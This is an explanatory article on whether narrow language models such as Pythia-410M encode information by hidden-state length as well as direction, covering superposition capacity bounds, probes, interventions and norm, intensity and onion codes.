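# Direction, length and dimension in language model hidden states: do smaller models encode information by scale?

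## The question and the vectors it concerns

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. At each layer, the network has one vector for each token, called the *hidden state*, and any information it has computed about the text by that layer must be encoded in these vectors. The length of the list is the model's *width*, or hidden dimension, written d. Models with fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) usually have a smaller width as well. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) study two models from the openly released Pythia family that fit this pattern. Both have 24 layers, but Pythia-410M has 410 million parameters and a width of 1024,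 while Pythia-1.4B has 1.4 billion parameters and a width of 2048.

Most research on these vectors treats a concept, such as "this text is French", as a direction and pays little attention to the hidden state's length. A narrow model has fewer dimensions in which to keep directions apart, so it might also use length to encode information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found this kind of code in small recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one token at a time and carry a single hidden state along. They named it an onion representation. They suspected that large language models might be under similar pressure, but did not test it. Whether small language models encode information by scale, meaning the length of their vectors, is an open question.

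### Hidden states and the residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the hidden state is a running sum. It begins as a vector that the model looks up for the token itself, h₀. Each layer then makes two additions. The attention module gathers information from the hidden states of other positions in the text and adds a vector aₖ. The multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, adds another vector mₖ. After layer k the hidden state is therefore

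hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

This running sum is the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a channel that all the components share. Every component adds to the same d numbers, and every later component computes its output from the total.

A component extracts information from the stream by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights. This takes the dot product of each row of the matrix with the hidden state, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the hidden state extends far in that row's direction, and zero when the two are at right angles. The model's last step works the same way. In the formula in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*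 (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state determines the token's probability.

The equation above omits the normalisation layer that rescales the hidden state to a standard size before a component works on it. Barez and colleagues leave this step out of their notation because, for a fixed input, it is close to a plain rescaling that one can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights. That shortcut is reasonable for questions about direction, but not for a question about length.

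### Norm and direction

Any vector other than zero splits into a length and a direction. The length, or *norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take a hidden state with only two numbers, (3, 4). Its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. In general

h = ‖h‖ · ĥ

where ‖h‖ is the norm and ĥ the direction. The vector (6, 8) has the same direction as (3, 4) and twice the norm. The vector (4, 3) has the same norm and a different direction, about 16 degrees away. The usual measure of agreement between directions is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and 0.96 for this last pair.

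A hidden state with d dimensions can be described by its norm, which is one number, and its direction, which takes d − 1 numbers. In Pythia-410M, the direction takes 1023. The norm is still worth considering because it varies between tokens, layers and contexts. Vardhan and Teja report typical norms of 15 to 25 in the middle layers of Pythia-410M.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for directions goes back to word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. In 2013 researchers reported that the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction represented gender. The pattern did not hold for every analogy. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

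The *linear representation hypothesis* carries the idea over to hidden states. Call any property of the input that a model represents a *feature*. The hypothesis holds that a hidden state is a weighted sum of feature vectors,

h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

where the vector vᵢ belongs to feature i and stays the same for every text, and the number zᵢ gives the strength of that feature in the text at hand. (In the barest version, from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the weights disappear and the hidden state is just the sum of the vectors for the concepts present.) Suppose "is French" has the vector (1, 0) and "is a question" has (0, 1). A text with strengths 3 and 4 then has the hidden state (3, 4), and a dot product with (1, 0) gives back the 3.

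Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that researchers often treat two claims as one, namely that the hidden state is a sum of feature vectors scaled by their strengths, and that a dot product is enough to recover each strength. The first claim can be true without the second when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature vectors then can't all be at right angles, so a dot product meant to measure one feature also picks up some of the others.

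Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. The strong form is easier to test, because one clear exception refutes it. Smith, replying to a reader, said that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of directions with specific functions would count against the strong form, and that people commonly rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature.

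Some exceptions to the hypothesis do not involve length. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found arranged in a circle. The circle lies in a plane rather than along the line that the hypothesis had led people to expect, but the day still depends on the vector's direction within that plane. A code in length would depart from the hypothesis differently, because (3, 4) and (6, 8) would mean different things despite pointing the same way. Vardhan and Teja observe that researchers usually state the hypothesis without mentioning magnitude.

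### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text from hidden states alone. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the hidden states at some layer, fits the classifier on part of them and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a score w·h + b from a learned weight vector w and a constant b. In the French example from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a score of this form gives the log-odds that the output language is French. If a linear probe is highly accurate on new texts, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

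A probe's success does not show that the model itself uses the information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer responding to it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. And a probe with many parameters can reach high accuracy by fitting noise, which is why careful researchers also train the probe on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and a probe gives evidence only about formation.

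The direction a linear probe finds can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the hidden state. Suppose hidden states have the form (z + n, n), where z is the feature and n is noise that affects both entries equally. The best linear probe has the weights (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the noise, but the feature moves the hidden state along (1, 0), 45 degrees away. The gap is larger in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) covers 150 probes on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each probe separated hidden states from which the model went on to solve a task from those where it failed. The median cosine between a probe's weight vector and the direction along which the two groups differed was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports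 that the best direction for reading a concept also differs from the best direction for pushing the model towards it, when the side effect on unrelated text is held fixed.

To find out what information a model uses, a researcher has to make an *intervention*, which means changing a hidden state in the middle of a run and comparing the output with that of an undisturbed run. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recommends this whenever the question is about use. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information that a probe had found and measured the effect on the prediction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the conditions for concluding that a model uses the information. The information must be present before removal, removing it must make the prediction worse, the drop must be larger than after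 removing an equal amount of random information, and putting the information back should bring performance close to where it was. Other interventions copy part of a hidden state from a run on one text into a run on another, or add a vector to change the output in a chosen way (steering). None of these methods is conclusive. If removal has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if it has a large effect, the removal may have damaged other features.

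These standard interventions also change length and direction together. For example, setting the first coordinate of (3, 4) to zero gives (0, 4), which is shorter and points in a different direction. An experiment on length has to change the hidden state's length while keeping its direction fixed.

### The argument for encoding by scale

The case that small models use length runs as follows.

1. A narrow model has room for fewer directions that it can keep apart.
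2. It needs more features than that room allows.
3. Length is available as a second way to store information.
4. Training finds this second way and uses it.

Smaller models therefore encode information by scale. Csordás and colleagues give a small example, a task that requires remembering which symbol stood at which position. By their count, a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position would require 300 directions in a hidden state of 64 numbers. If length marks the position, 30 directions are enough.

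The claim about room is mostly mathematical. A space of d dimensions holds exactly d mutually perpendicular directions, so if features had to be perpendicular to be kept apart, half the width would mean half the room. But a model may be able to use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number available then depends on how much error is tolerable when reading a feature, how many features are active at once, and whether features must be read by dot product alone. Garg and colleagues make this precise by asking how large d must be to recover m features with an error below ε when at most k of them are active. The argument would be much weaker if even a narrow model had far more room than it used.

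Evidence on need is harder to find because nobody can list the features a model has. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, don't give a reliable count. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and Barez and colleagues warn that the method can turn up interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Signs of crowding, such as feature vectors that overlap more in narrow models, would be better evidence. A small model may also have learned fewer features than a large one, so it might not be short of room.

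Every hidden state has a length, but length can encode information only if something later in the network responds differently to vectors that differ only in length, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8). Normalisation layers make it unclear whether this happens, so the architecture is relevant evidence. The precision of the number format is also relevant because it limits how many different lengths a network can distinguish.

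Even if all this holds, training could instead produce a model that tolerates more interference or drops rare features. Probes offer a first test of whether the length of the hidden state encodes a feature. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes trained on the raw hidden states, on the same states rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. If the length encodes a feature, rescaling should reduce accuracy, and the norm alone should predict the feature better than chance. Probes can't show whether the model uses the feature, so interventions are also needed. Vardhan and Teja design two that move the hidden state by the same distance, one by changing only its norm and the other by changing only its direction.

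Testing this requires comparing models that differ in width and in as little else as possible. The argument predicts that the narrower models rely more on length. If a model of width 2048 relies on length as much as one of width 1024, then a shortage of dimensions is probably not the reason they rely on it.

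## How many distinguishable directions a hidden state can hold

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, Pythia-410M could hold 1024 features in a hidden state and Pythia-1.4B could hold 2048. Both numbers are small compared with a language model's vocabulary, which often has more than 50,000 tokens, and the model also has to represent topics, grammar and facts.

A model can get past this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a theory of how neural networks do this and demonstrated it in small networks they trained. They note that earlier papers had speculated about superposition and that mathematicians had long studied the closely related topic of compressed sensing. Superposition causes interference, which is the error that other active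 features add when one feature is read. Whether a narrow model runs out of usable directions therefore depends on how fast interference grows as the width shrinks.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Call the cosine of the angle between two directions their overlap. Since directions have length 1, it equals their dot product.

Picking directions at random is an easy way to get many that are nearly perpendicular. One method is to toss a coin for each of a vector's d entries, writing +1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails, which gives the vector length 1. The overlap of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, or 0.125 at a width of 64, 0.031 at 1024 and 0.016 at 4096.

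In a large set, some pairs will overlap more than this. Garg and colleagues limit the risk with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of random terms. For a single pair, the probability that the overlap exceeds a tolerance μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). A set of m directions contains about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). If that number is below 1, at least one set of m directions must keep every overlap within μ. Solving for m gives

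m < exp(dμ²/4)

The number of directions grows exponentially with the width, so doubling the width squares the number. With a tolerance of 0.2, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at width 1024, about 780 million at 2048, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at 4096.

The formula gives a number of directions that is guaranteed to fit, but in narrow spaces this is far fewer than the space can hold. At width 64 with the same tolerance, it gives fewer than two directions, although 64 perpendicular ones exist. It is more useful to fix the number of directions and calculate how large the overlaps become. For 50,000 directions, the same formula keeps every overlap below about 0.82 at width 64, 0.21 at width 1024 and 0.10 at width 4096. A narrower model can therefore still give each of 50,000 features its own direction, but the directions lie closer together. Halving the width multiplies the upper limit on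 overlap by √2, or about 1.4.

Training might find a better arrangement than coin tosses, but there is a limit to how much better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a result known as the Welch bound. For n directions in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

To prove this, we put the overlaps in an n-by-n table, with ones on the diagonal because each vector has an overlap of 1 with itself. Since the vectors live in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to n. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is at least n²/d, the value it takes when there are d nonzero eigenvalues and they are all equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d, spread over the n(n − 1) off-diagonal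 entries. The average squared overlap between different vectors is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest can't be smaller than the average.

When n is much larger than d, the bound approaches 1/√d, the typical overlap of random directions. Random directions are already close to the best possible by average squared overlap. To meet the bound exactly, every pair of directions must have the same overlap, up to sign. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are an example. Such a set can have at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors, which is 2,080 at width 64 and 524,800 at width 1024. A vocabulary of 50,000 is therefore too large for such a set in 64 dimensions, but this limit doesn't rule one out in 1024.

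### Interference between active features

When two feature vectors overlap and only one of the features is active, the overlap produces a small false reading of the other. It causes no error when both features are absent, but these false readings build up when many features are active at once.

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and the hidden state is the sum of their vectors. Reading an absent feature by dot product ought to give 0, but it gives the sum of k overlaps. Each has a typical size of 1/√d, and the signs are random, so the overlaps partly cancel and their sum grows with √k instead of k. The typical interference is

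√(k/d)

The table below shows this calculation for 20 active features. For the last column, a reading above 0.5 counts as "present", and the interference is assumed to be normally distributed.

| Width | Typical overlap | Welch bound for 50,000 directions | Typical interference, 20 active | Absent features misread as present, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.56 | about 9,300 |
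| 1024 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.14 | about 9 |
| 4096 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.07 | effectively none |

At width 64, the interference is more than half the size of the signal, so a simple threshold doesn't work. At width 1024, the threshold makes a handful of errors, which a later layer might tolerate or filter out.

At a typical interference of 0.14, a model of width 64 could have only one feature active at a time, one of width 1024 could have 20, and one of width 4096 could have 80. Width limits how many features can be active together far more tightly than how many can exist, because the first number grows in proportion to width and the second grows exponentially. With 20 active features, the two Pythia models would have a typical interference of 0.14 at width 1024 and 0.10 at width 2048.

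These figures assume random directions and unrelated features. Real features tend to occur together in groups, such as those for French text and French place names. If the vectors within a group overlap with the same sign, their contributions add up without cancelling, so 20 overlaps of 0.031 come to 0.62. If training makes the vectors within a group perpendicular, its features don't interfere with one another.

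### Superposition in small trained networks

The geometry shows what a network could do. To see what training does, Elhage and colleagues built networks in which they knew the features in advance. The input is a list of feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller hidden state h, the weighted sum of the feature vectors, and then tries to recover each strength as

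ReLU(vᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the vector for feature i, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error of the recovered strengths, with more weight on features that the researchers chose to treat as important.

In one experiment, the network had five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

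Five unit vectors arranged in a regular pentagon show why sparsity matters. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.31, and the rest are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the five dot products, in order around the pentagon, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the active feature, reduced to 0.69. If two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, their dot products fall to 0.19 each, while the absent feature between them has a dot product of 0.62. After the same subtraction and replacement, only the absent feature has an output above zero.

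Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the cost of interference. For a network without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ (1 − ‖vᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls as more feature vectors reach length 1. The right-hand sum grows with the overlaps, and without a ReLU it always outweighs the gain from storing more features than dimensions. A ReLU changes this balance for sparse features, because when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative overlaps, and a negative bᵢ can remove small positive ones as well. The network then ignores each feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it a dimension of its own, and the switch between these states is abrupt. The researchers also observed networks giving perpendicular vectors to features that tended to occur together,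 which reduces interference where it would otherwise be worst.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. At a given sparsity, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored. This is much slower than the exponential growth that the geometry allows, probably because of interference between active features. If every feature is active a fixed fraction p of the time, a network that stores m features has about pm of them active at once. The typical interference is then √(pm/d), so m can grow only in proportion to d without increasing the interference, unless the features become rarer.

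Liu and colleagues trained a variant in which some features were more common than others. In one set of runs, with 1000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, they adjusted the training to push the feature vectors towards length 1. The networks then stored nearly all the features. About d²/2 of the vectors, mostly those of common features, grew longer than 1 and had overlaps close to the Welch bound. The others were shorter and overlapped more. Over a wide range of feature frequencies, the error was roughly proportional to the average number of active features and inversely proportional to the width. This matches the formula, since squaring √(k/d) gives k/d. Liu and colleagues report that the measured loss of real language models depends on width in a similar way.

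The toy networks give some support to the claim that narrow models have less room for features. At a fixed sparsity, halving the width halved the number of features they represented. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In the experiment with 400 features, the network only had to reproduce its input, and the features were statistically independent. A language model also has to compute with its features, and many of them tend to occur together.

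### How much width a dot product needs

Garg and colleagues set out to prove how wide a hidden state needs to be. They assume linear representation, meaning that the hidden state is a sum of m feature vectors, each multiplied by a strength between −1 and 1, with at most k of the strengths non-zero. They compare two requirements for recovering the strengths. General accessibility allows any decoding method. Linear accessibility requires each feature to have a reading vector wᵢ whose dot product with the hidden state is within ε of the true strength zᵢ. In both cases, the method must work for every combination of k features.

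If any decoding method is allowed, a width of the order of k log(m/k) is enough, a result from compressed sensing dating from 2006. If two different lists of strengths gave the same hidden state, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and the corresponding sum of feature vectors would be zero. To rule this out, any 2k of the feature vectors must be linearly independent, with some margin. For one group of 2k random vectors, the probability of failing shrinks exponentially as d grows. There are roughly (m/k) to the power 2k groups, so a width somewhat above the logarithm of that number, which is 2k log(m/k), makes it unlikely that any group fails. A decoder can then choose, from all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed hidden state, the one with the smallest total absolute strength. This recovers the strengths exactly, but it requires an optimisation procedure,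 whereas a network layer can only multiply by a matrix.

Linear accessibility needs more width, of the order of k² log m. The construction uses the random directions described above and reads each feature with the same vector that stores it. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can contribute at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading, even if all their contributions have the same sign. The tolerance is thus μ = ε/k, and putting this into the formula for random directions gives

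d ≈ 4k² log m / ε²

The square on k comes from the square on μ.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can do much better, because linear accessibility requires a width of at least the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k). Their proof uses the m-by-m table of dot products wᵢ · vⱼ, which has rank at most d and must have diagonal entries close to 1 for the readings to be accurate. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that if the rank of such a table is low, its off-diagonal entries can't all be tiny. If d is too small, any group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, which concerns how many links a network must have if every large group of points contains a linked pair, then implies that such pairs are very common. Some reading vector must have dot products larger than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these dot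 products have the same sign, and activating those k features together pushes the error above ε.

In both theorems, the number of features appears inside a logarithm. In the random construction, going from 50,000 features to 5 million raises the required width by about 43%, while doubling the number of active features quadruples it.

The bounds leave out constants, which matter a great deal at the widths of real models. For 50,000 features with 20 active at once, k log(m/k) is about 160 and k² log m is about 4,300. But with constants included, the construction needs a width of about 69,000 to keep the error at or below 0.5. It allows only two active features at width 1024 and four at 4096.

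The theorem covers the worst combination of features, while the table above describes a typical one, which is why 20 active features caused little trouble there at width 1024. For a typical combination, the interference on each reading is about √(k/d), and keeping all 50,000 readings within 0.5 takes a width of roughly 2k log m / ε², or about 1,700. The k² in the theorem comes from requiring accurate readings for every combination, including ones that no text would ever produce. A language model learns to do well on the texts it sees, so the figure for typical combinations is probably the better guide to how crowded it is. The theorem still shows that dot products cannot match a more complicated decoder when the guarantee has to cover every combination.

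Adding a ReLU and a constant to the reading step doesn't avoid this limit. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, where the dot product only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. A ReLU can remove small errors, as in the pentagon, but it can't reverse the order of two hidden states' dot products.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether several layers together can decode more than a single layer can, and how much a network could store without linear representation. They mention the non-linear codes that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks as one of the alternatives still to be analysed.

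### Different vectors for storing and reading

The random construction uses one vector per feature for both storing and reading, but the definitions allow separate storage and reading vectors. Suppose "is about cats" has the storage vector (1, 0) and "is happy" has the storage vector (1, 1). The two are 45 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.71. Reading the cat feature with (1, −1) and the happy feature with (0, 1) still recovers both strengths exactly, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's storage vector. For a text with cat strength 3 and happy strength 4, the hidden state is (7, 4), and the readings are 7 − 4 = 3 for cats and 4 for happy.

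Garg and colleagues show that this can go to extremes in high dimensions. They start with nearly perpendicular directions cᵢ and two further directions p and q, nearly perpendicular to those and to each other. They then set

vᵢ = cᵢ + λp  and  wᵢ = cᵢ + λq

With λ = 3, any two storage vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two reading vectors, while a feature's storage vector and its reading vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. The dot product wᵢ · vⱼ is still close to 0 for different features and close to 1 for the same feature. The required width is still of the order of k² log m, although the proof multiplies the constant factor by (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256.

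The construction depends on its vectors being long, with norms of about 3.2. Garg and colleagues prove that the oddities disappear if all storage and reading vectors must have norms close to 1. Under that constraint, as the allowed error shrinks, each feature's storage and reading vectors approach the same direction, and different features become nearly perpendicular. The reading vector (1, −1) in the first example is also longer than 1, so it would amplify any noise in the hidden state.

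A trained network can learn a milder version of this. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values, and in some of them one neuron handled two features with unequal weights. The incoming weights were 2 and −½, and the outgoing weights were ½ and 2. As a result, one feature interfered strongly with the other but received little interference in return, and a separate neuron suppressed the strong interference.

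This makes crowding harder to measure in real models. High cosines between storage vectors don't prove that features interfere, because the vectors may all share a component like p that is orthogonal to the reading vectors. Two hidden states can have a high cosine for the same reason. A proper measurement would compare each feature's reading vector with the storage vectors of the other features. Because reading and storage vectors can differ, the gap between probe directions and feature directions in trained models is also compatible with linear representation.

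### Features that need more than one dimension

So far, each feature has taken up one direction. But the days of the week take up a plane, because language models arrange them in a circle. A plane leaves less room for other features than a line does.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler features. The simpler features must either be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never be active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. The days of the week lie on a circle, which can't be split in either way because a point's position along one axis restricts its position along the other. The researchers found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

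Two of the models the researchers tested also use the circles. Asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B 29. The researchers replaced a day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. They also moved the point to different distances from the centre in Mistral 7B, and concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

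To count how many planes fit, the researchers require every direction in one plane to have an overlap of at most δ with every direction in another. This is a stricter condition than the one for single directions, because small overlaps between the axes can add up along a diagonal. If the largest features have D dimensions, their construction fits a number of features on the order of

(1/D) · exp(C · dδ²/D²)

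where C is a constant. The number is still exponential in the width, but the exponent shrinks by a factor of D². For planes, the guaranteed exponent at width 4096 is the same as the exponent for single directions at width 1024.

The true loss may be much smaller. The upper bound in the same paper replaces d with d − D in the exponent, which makes almost no difference for planes, and the gap between the two bounds is very large. The construction also assumes that every feature has the maximum number of dimensions. The researchers searched 1,000 groups of sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 and found few interpretable circles. They don't know whether multi-dimensional features are rare or their method missed most of them. If they are rare, they take up little of the available room in narrow or wide models.

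### Whether small models run out of room

The argument for encoding by scale also requires that a small model needs more features than it has room for. A small model very probably needs more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about them and other people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. A model that contains information about many such people must have a great many features, nearly all of them inactive at any moment.

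Features this rare add little to the interference on ordinary text. The number of features active at once matters more, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. Sparse autoencoders don't provide one, because their number of active entries depends on a training penalty that the researcher sets.

For models of ordinary size, whether a hidden state has enough dimensions to keep features distinguishable can depend on how many are active at once. A width of 1024 is easily enough for 20 active features. With 200, the typical interference at that width is 0.44, and a simple threshold would misread about 6,500 of 50,000 absent features as present. The recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which have as few as 64 dimensions, would have this problem with far fewer active features.

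If one language model is half as wide as another and the same number of features is active in both, the narrower model has about 1.4 times as much interference. This ratio is the same however many features are active.

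## Three things that encoding by scale can mean

A narrow model could avoid some of this interference if vector length stored part of the information. "Encoding by scale" can refer to at least three codes, which differ in how much capacity they add. In a *norm code*, the length of the whole hidden state carries a value. In an *intensity code*, each feature has its own direction, and the hidden state's component along that direction gives the feature's strength. In an *onion representation*, the network adds vectors of several lengths along the same direction, and each length marks a different item.

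Linear probes on the raw hidden states, on normalised hidden states (rescaled to length 1), and on their norms alone can help tell these codes apart.

### The norm of the whole hidden state

A norm code has the form

h = r(x) · u

where x is the value, r(x) is the length that stands for it, and u is a direction that carries everything else and does not depend on x. *Probing with Noise* (2022) raised the possibility that embeddings use their norm in this way for linguistic information.

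If a model uses a norm code, a norm-only probe recovers x, and a probe on normalised vectors does no better than chance. A linear probe on the raw hidden states computes r(x) · (w·u), where r(x) is the norm, w is the probe's weight vector and u is the hidden state's direction, so its success depends on how the directions are distributed. If all hidden states share a large common component, some w makes w·u nearly constant, and the probe's output is then roughly proportional to the norm. If the directions are spread evenly around the origin, w·u is negative as often as positive and the probe fails.

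A norm code counts against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. It also disturbs the features stored as directions, because raising x stretches the whole hidden state. If raising x doubled the hidden state's length, a text with a French strength of 3 and a question strength of 4 would move to 6 and 8. The dot product used to measure the French feature would rise just as it would for a text that is more French.

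The norm can also carry very little information. Suppose norms run from 10 to 30, and noise makes differences smaller than 2 unreadable. The usable norms are then 10, 12, 14, ..., 30, which makes 11 levels, or log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, shared by all the features that use the norm. That is enough for three yes/no features, which have 8 combinations, but not for four, which have 16. Twenty features would need about a million levels, and at the same spacing the norms would have to span about two million. If noise grows with the norm, so that each level has to be 20% above the last, only 7 levels fit between 10 and 30.

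Halving the noise doubles the number of distinguishable norm levels but adds only one bit. Since the norm is a single number, a norm code can make up for about one missing dimension, and Pythia-410M has 1024 fewer dimensions than Pythia-1.4B.

A range of 10 to 30 is wider than the range in some real models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports the variation in the norm of a prompt's last token, three quarters of the way through seven models. Averaged over ten collections of text, the standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Norms spread evenly between 10 and 30 would give about 30%. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8% of the mean, most norms would fall between 17 and 23, which is enough for about four levels, or 2 bits. Gemma's norms could encode more levels, but their variation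 need not carry information about any particular concept. For the concepts in that study, norm-only probes were close to chance in Gemma too.

### The amount along one direction

An intensity code is the weighted sum z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ from the linear representation hypothesis, where each strength zᵢ can take many values instead of just 0 and 1. The hypothesis already allows size to carry information in this way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah associates linear representation with two properties. "Composition as addition" means that features combine by adding their vectors, and "intensity as scaling" means that stretching a feature's vector makes the feature stronger without changing its meaning. Olah considers these properties more important than whether each feature has only one dimension.

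A linear probe reads an intensity code well, apart from interference. A norm-only probe usually learns little, because one feature makes up a small part of the hidden state. If a hidden state has norm 20, adding a perpendicular feature at strength 2 raises the norm to √404 ≈ 20.1, a 0.5% change that ordinary variation between texts would hide. Strengths of −4 and 4 also change the norm equally, so a norm-only probe can't distinguish them.

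After normalisation, the strength of 2 becomes about 0.1. This still differs from 0, so a probe can tell whether the feature is present. A probe for the exact strength loses some accuracy, because normalisation divides the strength by a norm that varies between texts. If the hidden state contains only one feature, strengths of 1 and 4 become identical. A drop in accuracy after normalisation therefore does not by itself establish a norm code.

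With an intensity code, each feature still needs its own direction, but the code could save dimensions by putting a quantity with many values along one direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied such a quantity in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where a line of fixed-width text ends, the model tracks how many characters the line already has.

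When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. Changing the count within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. A linear regression on the hidden states after the first layer also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, which on its own would suggest an amount along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension can't express so many values, while a separate dimension for each would be inefficient. At least for this quantity, the model used several dimensions where an intensity code would have used one.

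### One direction at several sizes

Csordás and colleagues illustrate the onion representation with a toy model that stores a sequence of tokens as

h = e(x₁) + γ · e(x₂) + γ² · e(x₃) + …

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, and e(xⱼ) is its vector, which is the same at every position. The factor γ is 0.4, so each token's vector gets 40% of the weight of the one before. If token A has the vector (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), the sequence AB becomes (1, 0.4), BA becomes (0.4, 1), and AA becomes (1.4, 0).

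To read the sequence, the network finds the token whose vector best matches h, outputs it and subtracts it. The second token is then the largest one left, and so on. This works for any sequence only if γ is below 0.5. With γ = 0.4, the sizes of all later tokens add up to at most 0.67, so they can't exceed the first token's size of 1 even if they are all the same token. With γ = 0.6, the B's in the sequence ABBB would add up to 1.18, so the network would output B first.

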